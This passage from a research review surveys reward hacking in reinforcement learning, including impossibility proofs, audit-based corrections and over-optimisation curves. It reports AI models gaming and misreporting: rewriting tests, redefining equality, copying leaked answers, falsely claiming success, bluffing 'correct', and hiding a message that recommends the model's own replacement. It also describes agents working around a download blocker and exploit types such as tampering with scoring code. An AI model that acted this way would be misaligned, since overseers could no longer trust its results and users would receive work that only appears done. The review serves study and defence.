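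Real exploits can work on many tasks. An object that compares as equal to anything, like the one o3 returned, will pass any grader that tests answers for equality. A model that has defined its own test function can do the same on the next programming problem, whatever its subject. By contrast, learning to solve one such problem properly may help with a few others at most.

### What the training record cannot reveal

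*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that no method is guaranteed to detect hacks from the record of a training run if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness. This holds even though the record contains every prompt, response and reward, along with the model's parameters and updates.

The proof compares two imaginary training runs with the same starting model, prompts, verifier and random choices. In one run, every response the verifier accepts is correct, while in the other, some accepted responses are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the updates are identical and the model continues to produce identical responses. Because the two complete records match, any detector must give the same result for both and be wrong about one of them (Proposition 4.1).

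Knowing that a run contains hacks isn't enough to identify them from its record. Suppose two runs both contain hacks and have identical records, but every accepted response that is correct in one run is a hack in the other. For any accepted response, a monitor that sees only the record must have at least a 50 per cent chance of mislabelling it in one of the two runs (Proposition 4.2). Adjusting the training runs into the same problem, because an update that makes hacks rarer in one run makes correct responses rarer in the other. No adjustment based on the record alone can therefore guarantee fewer hacks without a loss of correct responses (Proposition 4.3).

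This applies to the KL penalty too. It limits how far the probability of hacking can move from its starting value, whether the change is good or bad.

The result is limited because its proofs assume that any accepted response could be correct or incorrect. A programmer who reads code that redefines equality can tell that it doesn't solve the problem. That knowledge rules out the hypothetical run in which the code is correct, so the impossibility proof no longer applies. The monitors that METR and AISI used to read transcripts rely on this kind of outside knowledge. The proofs do show that collecting more rewards from the same verifier can't replace that knowledge.

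### What audits add

An *audit* shows whether an accepted response is really correct. Moya and his co-authors use audits to estimate the direction of parameter change that makes hacking more likely, then move the parameters in the opposite direction.

A naive correction that suppresses hacks can also suppress correct responses, since both depend on the same parameters. The method therefore removes the part of the correction that would change how fast acceptance grows. Every accepted response is either correct or a hack, so whatever the remaining correction takes away from hacks, it must add to correct responses.

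Theorem 5.1 states that when this correction outweighs the push towards hacks from the verifier's reward, hacks become less common and correct responses more common. Under a further assumption about the correction's strength, the theorem also limits the hacked share throughout a stretch of training. The limit is a weighted average of the starting share *q*(0) and a long-run level *F*:

$$q(t) \le w\,q(0) + (1-w)\,F, \qquad F = \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}, \qquad w = e^{-\lambda\kappa t}.$$

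Here λ is the size of the correction, κ measures how effective it is, and *D* is an upper limit on the pressure towards hacking. The weight *w* starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero, so the effect of the initial hacked share fades. If the pressure continues, some hacking may remain. A stronger correction lowers *F*. The theorem requires accurate audits that cover every hack the model might produce, which is a demanding condition. Partial audits can also work if they point the correction in roughly the right direction.

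The paper includes a test on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, and the verifier checked only the last two digits of the 12-digit answer. Each prompt also contained a hint that had the right last two digits but errors earlier, so copying the hint was a hack that passed the check. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on a mix of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers.

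The table gives averages over five runs of 20 rounds each, measured on new prompts.

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with every accepted response audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with a quarter of accepted responses audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The model trained without audits had almost completely stopped doing the task, yet all three trained models had nearly perfect acceptance rates. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses preserved most of the benefit and took only 72 audits per run on average.

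The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can amplify a hack, but the model didn't have to discover this one. Earlier training had demonstrated it, and hacked answers already outnumbered correct ones when reinforcement learning began. The refinement that protects acceptance also mattered less than the theory might suggest. It raised correctness faster early on, but with full audits the naive correction ended slightly higher, at 98.4 per cent.

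Audits also have to lower the reward for a caught hack far enough. Suppose four of 16 responses pass, all four are hacks, and an audit catches them all. If the trainer gives them the same reward as an ordinary failure, all 16 rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues instead put a caught hack as far below a failure as a pass is above it. In their programming environment, a pass earned 3.5, an ordinary failure 0.5 and a caught hack −2.5, so in this example the audit would reverse the sign of every response's advantage without changing its size.

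They also audited the groups with the fewest passes first, where an undetected hack gets its largest advantage. The model initially hacked in about a quarter of its responses, but hacking fell almost to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When they audited groups in random order with the same penalty and budget rule, the hack rate was between 36 and 52 per cent late in training. Both results depend on having a second verifier that the model can't fool.

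### When bluffing pays better than trying

In the experiment with copied hints, a correct answer earned as much reward as a hack. Often, though, an honest attempt might earn nothing, while a dishonest one reliably earns reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what reinforcement learning does in that situation.

One of their tasks is to decide whether a short program is correct. The model can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. It can also answer "correct", which tests can't prove. The model receives a reward of *b* for answering "correct", without any check, and *r* for answering "buggy" if the program fails on the given input. When the program is buggy, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns *b*, while an honest attempt earns *r* only with probability *w*, the model's success rate at finding a failing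 input.

A GRPO update compares the two kinds of answer directly, so on these programs it favours honesty when *wr* is greater than *b* and bluffing when it is smaller. If the success rate is 70 per cent, for example, the reward for the honest answer must be more than about 1.43 times the reward for the bluff to favour honesty.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics (where the safe option was to answer "I don't know"). They counted a run as collapsed if, by the end, the model gave the honest kind of answer in at most 20 per cent of the cases where it could bluff. No run that started with *wr*/*b* above 1 collapsed. Runs that started well below 1 usually did, but some that started just below it recovered.

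They recovered because training changes *w*. While bluffs crowd out honest attempts, the checker still rewards the honest attempts that succeed, so the model gets better at them. If its success rate rises far enough before honest attempts disappear, they start to earn more reward than bluffs and become more common again. Four runs on one set of logic puzzles started at a ratio of 0.95. Honesty fell to between 6 and 48 per cent, then recovered to between 68 and 85 per cent as the success rate rose from 77 to about 86 per cent. At 0.93, one of two runs recovered, and at 0.80 none did.

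To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random. The average reward was the same at the start, but getting better at the task no longer increased it. They compared nine matched pairs of runs that started below the threshold. All nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the nine runs with a checker stayed honest or became honest again. This is good evidence that the chance to improve preserves or restores honesty, although the number of runs is small.

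The simple rule leaves out the programs that really are correct. Rewarding the model for calling these correct also makes it more likely to call buggy programs correct. This happens because the parameters are shared, like the logit in the toy example, but here the rewarded answers are honest. The effect explains why some runs above the threshold became less honest before they improved.

Removing the correct programs from training fixed this. After ten steps, one model recognised 92 per cent of buggy programs, compared with 26 per cent when training included both kinds. By step 30, however, it labelled every correct program as buggy. Giving a much larger reward for the honest answer had a similar side effect. When *wr*/*b* started at 3, two code models recognised only 45 and 52 per cent of correct programs after 100 steps, down from 80 and 74 per cent.

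A better approach was to start with a high reward for honesty and lower it once the model had improved. On the harder logic puzzles, three runs trained this way ended between 78 and 82 per cent honest, compared with between 20 and 47 per cent for three runs that had the lower reward from the start.

The models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many conditions had only one run. Bottman and Oblomkov also deliberately built an incentive for dishonesty into the reward. In the logic puzzles, a checker could confirm either answer, and when they rewarded only confirmed answers, the model stayed at least 90 per cent honest throughout. The threshold is most relevant to tasks like judging code, where one of the answers is hard to confirm.

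Bottman and Oblomkov also used the logic puzzles to test whether models that no longer answered honestly still represented the correct answer internally. Each puzzle asked whether a statement followed from some facts and rules. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish statements that followed from those that didn't. They later applied the same probe to ten collapsed models, which answered that nearly every statement followed. Given one statement of each kind, the probe still ranked them correctly 92 to 99 per cent of the time, so the models had kept the information that distinguishes them.

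## Does reinforcement learning cause the cheating, or only reveal it?

Models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning tend to cheat more than models that have had little. Training may have created this tendency by rewarding exploits, which made the models more inclined to look for them. Or the models may have been willing to take shortcuts all along, and training only made them able to find and carry them out.

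The exploit rate alone can't show whether reinforcement learning causes cheating or only reveals it, because it depends on both the model's ability to cheat and its inclination to do so. Suppose a model could carry out an exploit in 20 per cent of runs and does so in half of those, for an exploit rate of 10 per cent. If training raises the 20 per cent to 80 and changes nothing else, the exploit rate rises to 40 per cent, even though the model is no more inclined to cheat. To attribute the cheating to training, a study has to hold ability fixed, measure it separately, or change only the reward.

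### Changing only the verifier

Helff and colleagues did the last of these with their train puzzles, in which a model should infer a rule but can pass by listing each train's label. They trained two copies of an open model, Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, for about 500 steps with identical settings except for the verifier. One verifier accepted any output that labelled the given trains correctly. The other first renamed all the trains and cars, so that "train0" might become "t1". A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't.

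When the model was trained with the lenient verifier, its scores on the lenient and strict checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the lenient score kept rising while the strict one levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale that goes up to 10. With the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout training. Both copies of the model started with the same abilities and went through reinforcement learning, so the obvious explanation for the difference is what each verifier rewarded. The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from one run per verifier, on one kind of puzzle.

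The same study provides weak evidence that longer training may lead to more shortcuts. Olmo-3 32B used no shortcuts on 1,000 puzzles, while Olmo-3.1 32B, which had a longer RLVR stage, used 13. The newer model was worse at finding real rules on the easier puzzles and no better on the harder ones, so greater skill at the intended task doesn't explain the shortcuts. Thirteen in a thousand is still a low rate, and the older model's result shows that RLVR doesn't always produce this behaviour.

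A similar experiment with ordinary weak tests had a different result. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained a small coding model on 250 short Python problems, using either the original tests as the reward, about three per problem, or about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Each reward scheme had five runs of 400 steps. The study fixed its main comparisons in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results.

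The weak tests inflated the reward by about 8 percentage points but did little measurable harm. On new problems, the models trained with the stronger tests finished only 0.2 points ahead, with an upper bound of 0.75. Wrongly accepted programs were as common in the first steps as later on, and training for twice as long did not increase them. The models had also produced the same wrong outputs before this training began. An audit of all 2,821 wrongly accepted programs from the main model found that just under half contained real bugs. (The rest may say more about the stricter tests than about the programs.)

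The study suggests, as an exploratory interpretation, that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the models were already making and did not teach them a new way to exploit the tests. This is hardly cheating, since the programs looked like honest attempts. The two experiments may disagree because listing labels works on every train puzzle, whereas each weak test suite accepts its own set of wrong programs. The gradient analysis above suggests that training reinforces a trick much more when it works on every problem. The coding models were also very small, at 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and might not have found a general exploit even if one existed.

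### Hacks learned before reinforcement learning began

After a model's initial training on text, developers usually begin with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, often written by a stronger model. If some of those examples are hacks, the model may already tend to cheat when reinforcement learning starts.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, tested this with the kind of arithmetic game Li and colleagues used, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its solution in one file, the test is in another, and the model can edit both. It can therefore pass by solving the problem, changing the target or the numbers, or rewriting the test so that it always passes. The reward depends only on the test result, but the researchers can also easily check the arithmetic, so they know exactly how often a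 model hacks.

They first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone. Two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. So a model doesn't always exploit a loophole when it's rewarded for doing so.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models that hadn't hacked on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, before running the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, which is a common way to filter such data. About 1.2 per cent, or fewer than 200, were hacks. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a correct answer.

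After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. Once reinforcement learning began, most of them started to exploit the test within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached hack rates of 80 to 90 per cent during training, and Qwen2.5-7B hacked 96 per cent of the time in its final evaluation. The hack rate of Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

The most informative comparison is with a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that learned from the same solutions with the hacks removed, then had identical reinforcement learning with the same flawed reward. It hardly hacked at all, and it solved about 78 per cent of the problems correctly, more than in any other condition. Hacking also fell, to below 20 per cent, when Khalifa and colleagues left the hacks in the examples but deducted between 0.25 and 0.75 from the reward for each detected hack.

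The contaminated examples alone left this model with a hack rate near zero, as did reinforcement learning alone, but together they produced a model that cheated nearly every time. Because cheating was so rare beforehand, reinforcement learning seems to have done more than reveal an existing tendency, though the examples also seem to be part of the cause.

Some models seem to have resisted because hacks made up such a small share of their examples. Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20 per cent of the time after the original fine-tuning. Khalifa and colleagues then gave it smaller sets of 2,000 examples in which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were hacks, and it ended up hacking about 80 per cent of the time with all three. The 5 per cent set contained only 100 hacks, fewer than the original set, so the proportion seems to matter more than the number. (The smaller sets also gave the model far fewer honest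 examples, which could be part of the explanation.)

The examples may also determine which hack a model uses. When Qwen2.5-7B hacked, it nearly always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that had learned to hack without examples, always changed the target instead. Because these are different models, the examples may not explain the difference, but Qwen2.5-3B's behavior shows that reinforcement learning can produce a hack nobody demonstrated.

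Hacking also spread to HumanEval, a standard coding test the models hadn't trained on. Among solutions from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4 per cent in the original model to 41 per cent after both stages of training. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3 per cent after fine-tuning and 17 per cent after reinforcement learning. The models could not use their earlier hack here, and instead wrote the expected answers to the visible tests into their code. A language model judged which solutions cheated, and its agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial, but labelling error is unlikely to explain the whole increase from 4 to 41 per cent.

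*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same game and found that a model trained with RLVR on the flawed reward quickly learned to exploit it. Adding a second reward, learned from demonstrations of the task, led to very little hacking, even though 10 per cent of the demonstrations were hacks. The resulting model was nearly as accurate as one trained on the true reward. Demonstrations that include some hacks therefore don't always lead to cheating. The effect depends on how the training uses them, and here the mostly honest demonstrations discouraged the exploit.

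### Exploits that appear as training goes on

These experiments used small models and loopholes that the researchers knew about. Qwen (2026) describes something similar in the training of a product, the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next. The tasks were real software bugs, many taken from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the fixes were often still on the site. The Qwen team removed the obvious ways to find the fixes, including each project's link to GitHub and the labels and branches that could lead to later versions.

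In the later stages of reinforcement learning, the agent found other ways to cheat. It tried to reconnect the project to GitHub, or downloaded a fresh copy with the full history. Qwen left internet access on, because agents need it to install software and read documentation, but blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and one of a few words associated with downloading. The agent was told that the action was prohibited. Qwen's staff then read transcripts and concluded that the hacking had effectively stopped.

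This report is valuable because it comes from a real training run, but it fits both explanations. Rare hacks that earn reward should become common late in training, as they did here. But Qwen attributes the new exploits to growing capability, and the run with the blocker offers some support for this. The agent went from about 50 turns per task to about 130, so it was getting better at long sequences of actions.

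The blocker doesn't show whether reinforcement learning causes the cheating, because it removed both the opportunity to hack and the reward for hacking. One would have to switch the blocker off after training to see whether a model trained without rewarded hacks is less inclined to cheat. Qwen doesn't report such a test or how common the hacks were.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which several models learned to exploit loopholes deliberately left in their training. The experiments were presented at a conference in July 2026. In one, a model answered questions and then reported whether its answers were correct. When checks on these reports were rare, it learned to claim success every time. In another, a model learned to refuse harmful requests written in one style and comply with those written in another. A third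 experiment rewarded summaries for sharing words with a reference text, and a fourth let the model change its own score.

In the first two cases, the models stumbled on the exploit, were rewarded for it and then used it more often. With the summaries, the shortcut earned reward from the beginning. According to IBM Research, learning one exploit also helped models discover others, and a "student" model fine-tuned on a cheating "teacher" cheated more, much as in Countdown-Code. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can amplify a chance discovery, but IBM gives no rates, so we can't tell how often this happens.

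### The same model before and after

These findings provide little evidence about how models behave on tasks that don't resemble their training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models, each with one model from before reinforcement learning for reasoning and one from after: DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two versions of OLMo-3 32B.

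They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. Three involve coding or a command line. In one of these, the model has to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty, so it can only make up an answer or report the problem. In the other two, the model writes a program, and one of the tests for it is incorrect. Of the remaining five settings, one has a customer-service agent that can avoid a bad rating by not sending angry customers the feedback link, one has a salesperson who can meet a quota by recording an invalid sale, one has an email assistant that can hide a message recommending its replacement, and two are multiple-choice settings where a bad answer scores highly.

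The later model gamed the task more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32 to 170 per cent. The rate rose by an average of 301 per cent in the coding settings, to about four times the original rate, and by an average of 43 per cent in the others. The training had included a lot of mathematics and code, so this is roughly what one would expect if models learn to cheat in training and then do the same on similar tasks.

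But some of the increase comes from greater ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models struggled to make progress in the more complicated settings, including the one with the empty file, and often never reached the point where they could cheat. The 301 per cent figure includes that setting. Ability is a weaker explanation for the increase outside coding, because picking a multiple-choice answer described in the prompt as high-scoring takes almost no skill.

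The models in these pairs also differ in more than RLVR. Some of the later models were also trained with reward models, and the later OLMo model had another kind of preference training. The earlier OLMo model was trained on reasoning written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which are later models in other pairs. It may already have picked up some of their behavior, and the OLMo pair did show the smallest increase.

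Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't rule out a third possibility. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models a general style of reasoning in which they pay close attention to how they will be scored, and this may have made them cheat more even if no exploit ever earned reward. If so, fixing every verifier would not stop the cheating. Helff and colleagues' strict verifier prevented the shortcut on their own puzzles, but they don't report how the model trained with it behaved on other tasks.

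Letting a model think for longer can change what it can do without any further training. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested at low and high reasoning effort gamed the tasks more at high effort, but the differences were small, and for three of the six the error bars overlapped. Every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced the gaming, and two Claude models gamed the tasks as much or more with no reasoning at all. The effect was stronger on Helff and colleagues' 1,000 puzzles, where GPT-5 mini used no shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Testing it only at low effort would have missed its tendency to cheat.

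The alternatives a model is allowed also matter. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models that they could skip a task they couldn't solve, the rate of invented answers to the empty file fell below 3 per cent for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7 per cent.

#### The DeepSeek comparison

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports a much larger difference between two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The benchmark gives a model a command line and four families of tasks: building a data pipeline, investigating logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing damaged records. Each has six steps, which the model can face one at a time or in chains where each step depends on the one before. A model can complete all of them without cheating.

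Fixed rules search the activity log for six kinds of exploit: reading leaked answers, tampering with the scoring code, faking the results of earlier steps, exploiting the way the grader reads the agent's output, writing code that handles only the visible tests, and trying to crash the evaluation. In one run, o3 found a hidden file with the answers and copied them. This took two actions, while the honest route took about eight. In another, R1-Zero was supposed to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, saw that the script never opened the model file, and submitted made-up results with an empty file.

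Each step also has a harder variant, with more data or tighter limits but the same opportunities to cheat. The exploit rates for some of the 13 models were as follows.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder variants |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |

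The two DeepSeek models share the same architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero then went straight to reinforcement learning, while V3 had supervised fine-tuning and some reinforcement learning. To know what reinforcement learning added, we would need the exploit rate of the base model that both started from. If the base model cheated about as often as R1-Zero, we should conclude that V3's fine-tuning suppressed cheating and that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning did not increase it.

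A base model might well fail at most of these tasks, which would make that comparison hard to interpret too. So Thaman treats the result as associated with R1-Zero's post-training as a whole.

The exact figures may also be unreliable, because they don't seem to fit the sample size. Each family had 10 instances of six steps, so a single exploit would give a rate of about 1.7 per cent, yet the paper reports a rate between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent for V3 in every family. The gap between the models is so large that this probably doesn't change which one had the higher rate.

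Thaman finds the same pattern at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google: the model that relies more on reinforcement learning for reasoning has the higher rate of cheating. This finding depends on how the models are classified. For Anthropic, Thaman treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.9 per cent) as the model that relies more on reinforcement learning and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (zero), as the one that relies less. Outsiders don't know how much reinforcement learning either model had, and if the newer one had more, this pair would be evidence against the pattern.

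Results on the harder variants give some support to the idea that training reveals a tendency to cheat. An honest solution took a median of 23 actions, compared with 12 on the standard tasks, and all 13 models cheated more often. V3's rate rose more than sixfold, so it evidently cheats when honest work is difficult enough. R1-Zero cheated 23 times as often as V3 on the standard tasks but only about six times as often on the harder ones.

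Opportunity also had a large effect. Without retraining the models, Thaman protected the files used for scoring, hid the leaked answers and checked each step more strictly. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while task success barely changed (83.2 and 82.8 per cent).

### Able to cheat, but not inclined to

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes a mostly failed attempt to produce hacking through reinforcement learning. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable verifier and put hints about the exploits in the problem descriptions. It then trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in many ways. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were just buggy programs that passed weak tests.

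The group then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 per cent of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 per cent, while Qwen fell below 5 per cent.

This experiment comes closer than any of the before-and-after comparisons to separating a model's ability to cheat from its tendency to do so. GPT-OSS and Qwen were about equally able to find the exploits, but GPT-OSS used them at least five times as often without being asked to. Ability alone therefore can't explain how often a model cheats. The experiment doesn't show what caused the difference, because the two model families differ in their whole training history. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's weaker tendency to generalise from the examples also explains why it was slow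 to learn hacking from rewards.

The result fits with Countdown-Code, where Qwen3-8B did not learn to hack from reinforcement learning alone but did so readily after training on a few contaminated examples. Even when exploiting a loophole is rewarded, a model may not learn to do it if it hardly ever tries.

### Gaming without training on the task

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, look for gaming in models that were not trained on the task. They turned small grid-based games into text. The model sees the grid and the available moves, but not the goal. Each game has a visible reward and a hidden score that measures what the designers really want.

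One of the games is similar to the CoastRunners boat race, but simpler. Much like the boat in that race, GPT-5-mini went back and forth between two squares to keep collecting the same reward, and it noted in its reasoning that it was doing so. It averaged about 9 points on the visible reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking went round the track and averaged 24, so the loop looks more like bad play than a successful exploit.

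A game with a supervisor is a better example, because there the visible reward was higher than the hidden score. GPT-4.1-mini, for instance, averaged a visible reward of about 15 and a hidden score of 0.4. But the models took the hazardous shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present, so they weren't taking advantage of its absence. They also had to guess the goal of the game. In the boat race, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22.

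These games therefore give only weak evidence that models tend to cheat before any reinforcement learning. Çağatan and Zhao point out that the commercial models they tested had typically been trained with reinforcement learning on code and mathematics. Qwen's "Thinking" model, which reasons at length, did better in the boat race than its "Instruct" counterpart. If training for reasoning always encouraged gaming, we would expect it to have done worse.

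They also trained smaller Qwen models directly on the visible reward. This reliably raised the visible reward, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes got worse. They argue that the models were already competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and settled on it before discovering a safer one. On this account, existing ability determines which strategies the model tries first, and reinforcement learning makes one of them dominant.

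### How much of this to attribute to RLVR

Experiments that change only the reward support the firmest causal claim, that a flawed verifier can turn a rare shortcut into a model's usual behaviour. The cause is the combination of reinforcement learning and the flaw, since Helff and colleagues' other model had just as much reinforcement learning without the flaw and didn't learn the shortcut. Countdown-Code shows that what happens before reinforcement learning can also determine whether a model makes this change. When a developer filters example solutions only by whether they pass the tests, that filter is part of the cause.

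Comparisons between released models are much less precise. The four open pairs make it likely that training for reasoning increases gaming on unfamiliar tasks, but they don't show how much of the increase comes from ability, inclination or other changes between the two versions. The same is true of the DeepSeek figures of 0.6 and 13.9 per cent, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much cheating RLVR adds.

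A fairly easy next step would be to use EleutherAI's two prompts, one that asks for exploits and one that doesn't, on versions of a model saved throughout its training. If the model's success when asked stayed about the same while its unprompted cheating rose, training would have made it more inclined to cheat. Successive versions of o3 increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, which is some evidence of such a change. Usually only developers can run these tests on the largest models.

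## Does more optimisation against a fixed proxy make failure more likely?

More optimisation against a fixed proxy tends to help at first and can do harm later, depending on the kind of errors the proxy makes. Optimisation here means anything that raises the proxy score, such as more training steps, a smaller penalty for moving away from the starting policy, or picking the best of more responses.

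Wang and colleagues suggest a general reason to expect harm. A simple score can give the same mark to a valid proof and a fabricated one, and they hypothesise that stronger optimisation then pushes the policy towards whichever is easier to produce. Most of the relevant experiments and theorems date from 2022 to 2024 and concern small agents or learned reward models, so it isn't clear how much of this work applies to RLVR.

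### Why almost any proxy can fail

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. If *J* is a policy's average reward, this means that there are policies π and π′ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

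A change from π to π′ would look like progress but make things worse.

One example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic and the bedroom. If the robot's only choice is whether to clean each room, this proxy is unhackable, because a plan that scores higher than another on the proxy is never worse for the owner.

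Now suppose the robot can also act at random. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, its work is worth 1.5 to the owner on average and scores 0.5 on the proxy. If it cleans only the attic, its work is worth 1 and scores 1, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy score.

The same thing happens in general because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing. If the policy can shift these frequencies slightly in any direction, some shift will raise one reward and lower another that has different weights. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or gives them all the same score and is therefore useless. A language model can always shift how often it gives each response, so by this definition a test suite that accepts even one wrong program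 is hackable.

The theorem shows that a bad pair of policies exists, but not that training will move from the better one to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues make no assumptions about the path training takes, and they say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts disagreements that nobody needs to worry about. An agent learning to wash dishes could in theory solve climate change instead and get a low score for it, but is very unlikely to find that policy. We need experiments to find out what training does in practice.

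### A curve that rises and then falls

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for pairs of responses, then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

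They measured how far the policy had moved by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With the starting policy's gold score set to zero, the gold score *R* followed one of two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

*Best-of-n* selection samples *n* responses to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without training the policy further. In both formulas, *b* determines how strongly the curve bends downwards. Gao and colleagues fitted *a* and *b* separately for the two methods.

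For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so we can express the curve in terms of the number of responses, *n*. The following values use *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Responses per prompt (*n*) | Distance (*d*) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 (the peak) |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
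| about 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

A hundred responses are enough to reach 94 per cent of the peak. Increasing the number of responses from 1,400 to 60,000 loses only about 7 per cent of the peak, although the proxy score would normally keep rising. Gao and colleagues tested no more than 60,000 responses, so the return to zero is an extrapolation.

The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak than the best-of-*n* curve. It returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, while the best-of-*n* curve does so at twice the distance. Reinforcement learning also covers much more distance for the same improvement, so *d* isn't a good way to compare how hard the two methods optimise.

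Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in true reward by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Picking responses with high scores then favours high noise as well as high true reward, so on average the true reward keeps rising, but by only half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues think the true reward falls mainly because optimisation produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

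This explanation fits their finding that larger reward models and more preference data reduced over-optimisation. Policy size made little difference, though they tried only two sizes. A KL penalty did not improve the policy's gold score at a given distance. It had the same effect as stopping early, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Later work has found similar patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of preference data to the law. Their law explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

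The rise and fall therefore seems reliable for learned rewards. But these studies use a model in place of human judges, so they don't measure any further gap between that model and what people want. The scores in these curves can also keep rising, unlike an RLVR score, which can't go higher than a pass.

### When the fall is sudden

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty proxies in four simulations: road traffic, a Covid response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. As they made the agents' neural networks larger, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five the fall was sudden. A developer who checked the true reward from time to time might notice a gradual decline before it did much harm, but these sudden declines came with little warning.

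In the traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway and was rewarded for the average speed of all the cars, a proxy for short commutes. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose, but the average commute got much longer because some passengers never arrived. The true reward dropped sharply because the larger networks had switched to a different strategy, and nothing in the smaller networks' behaviour suggested that they would.

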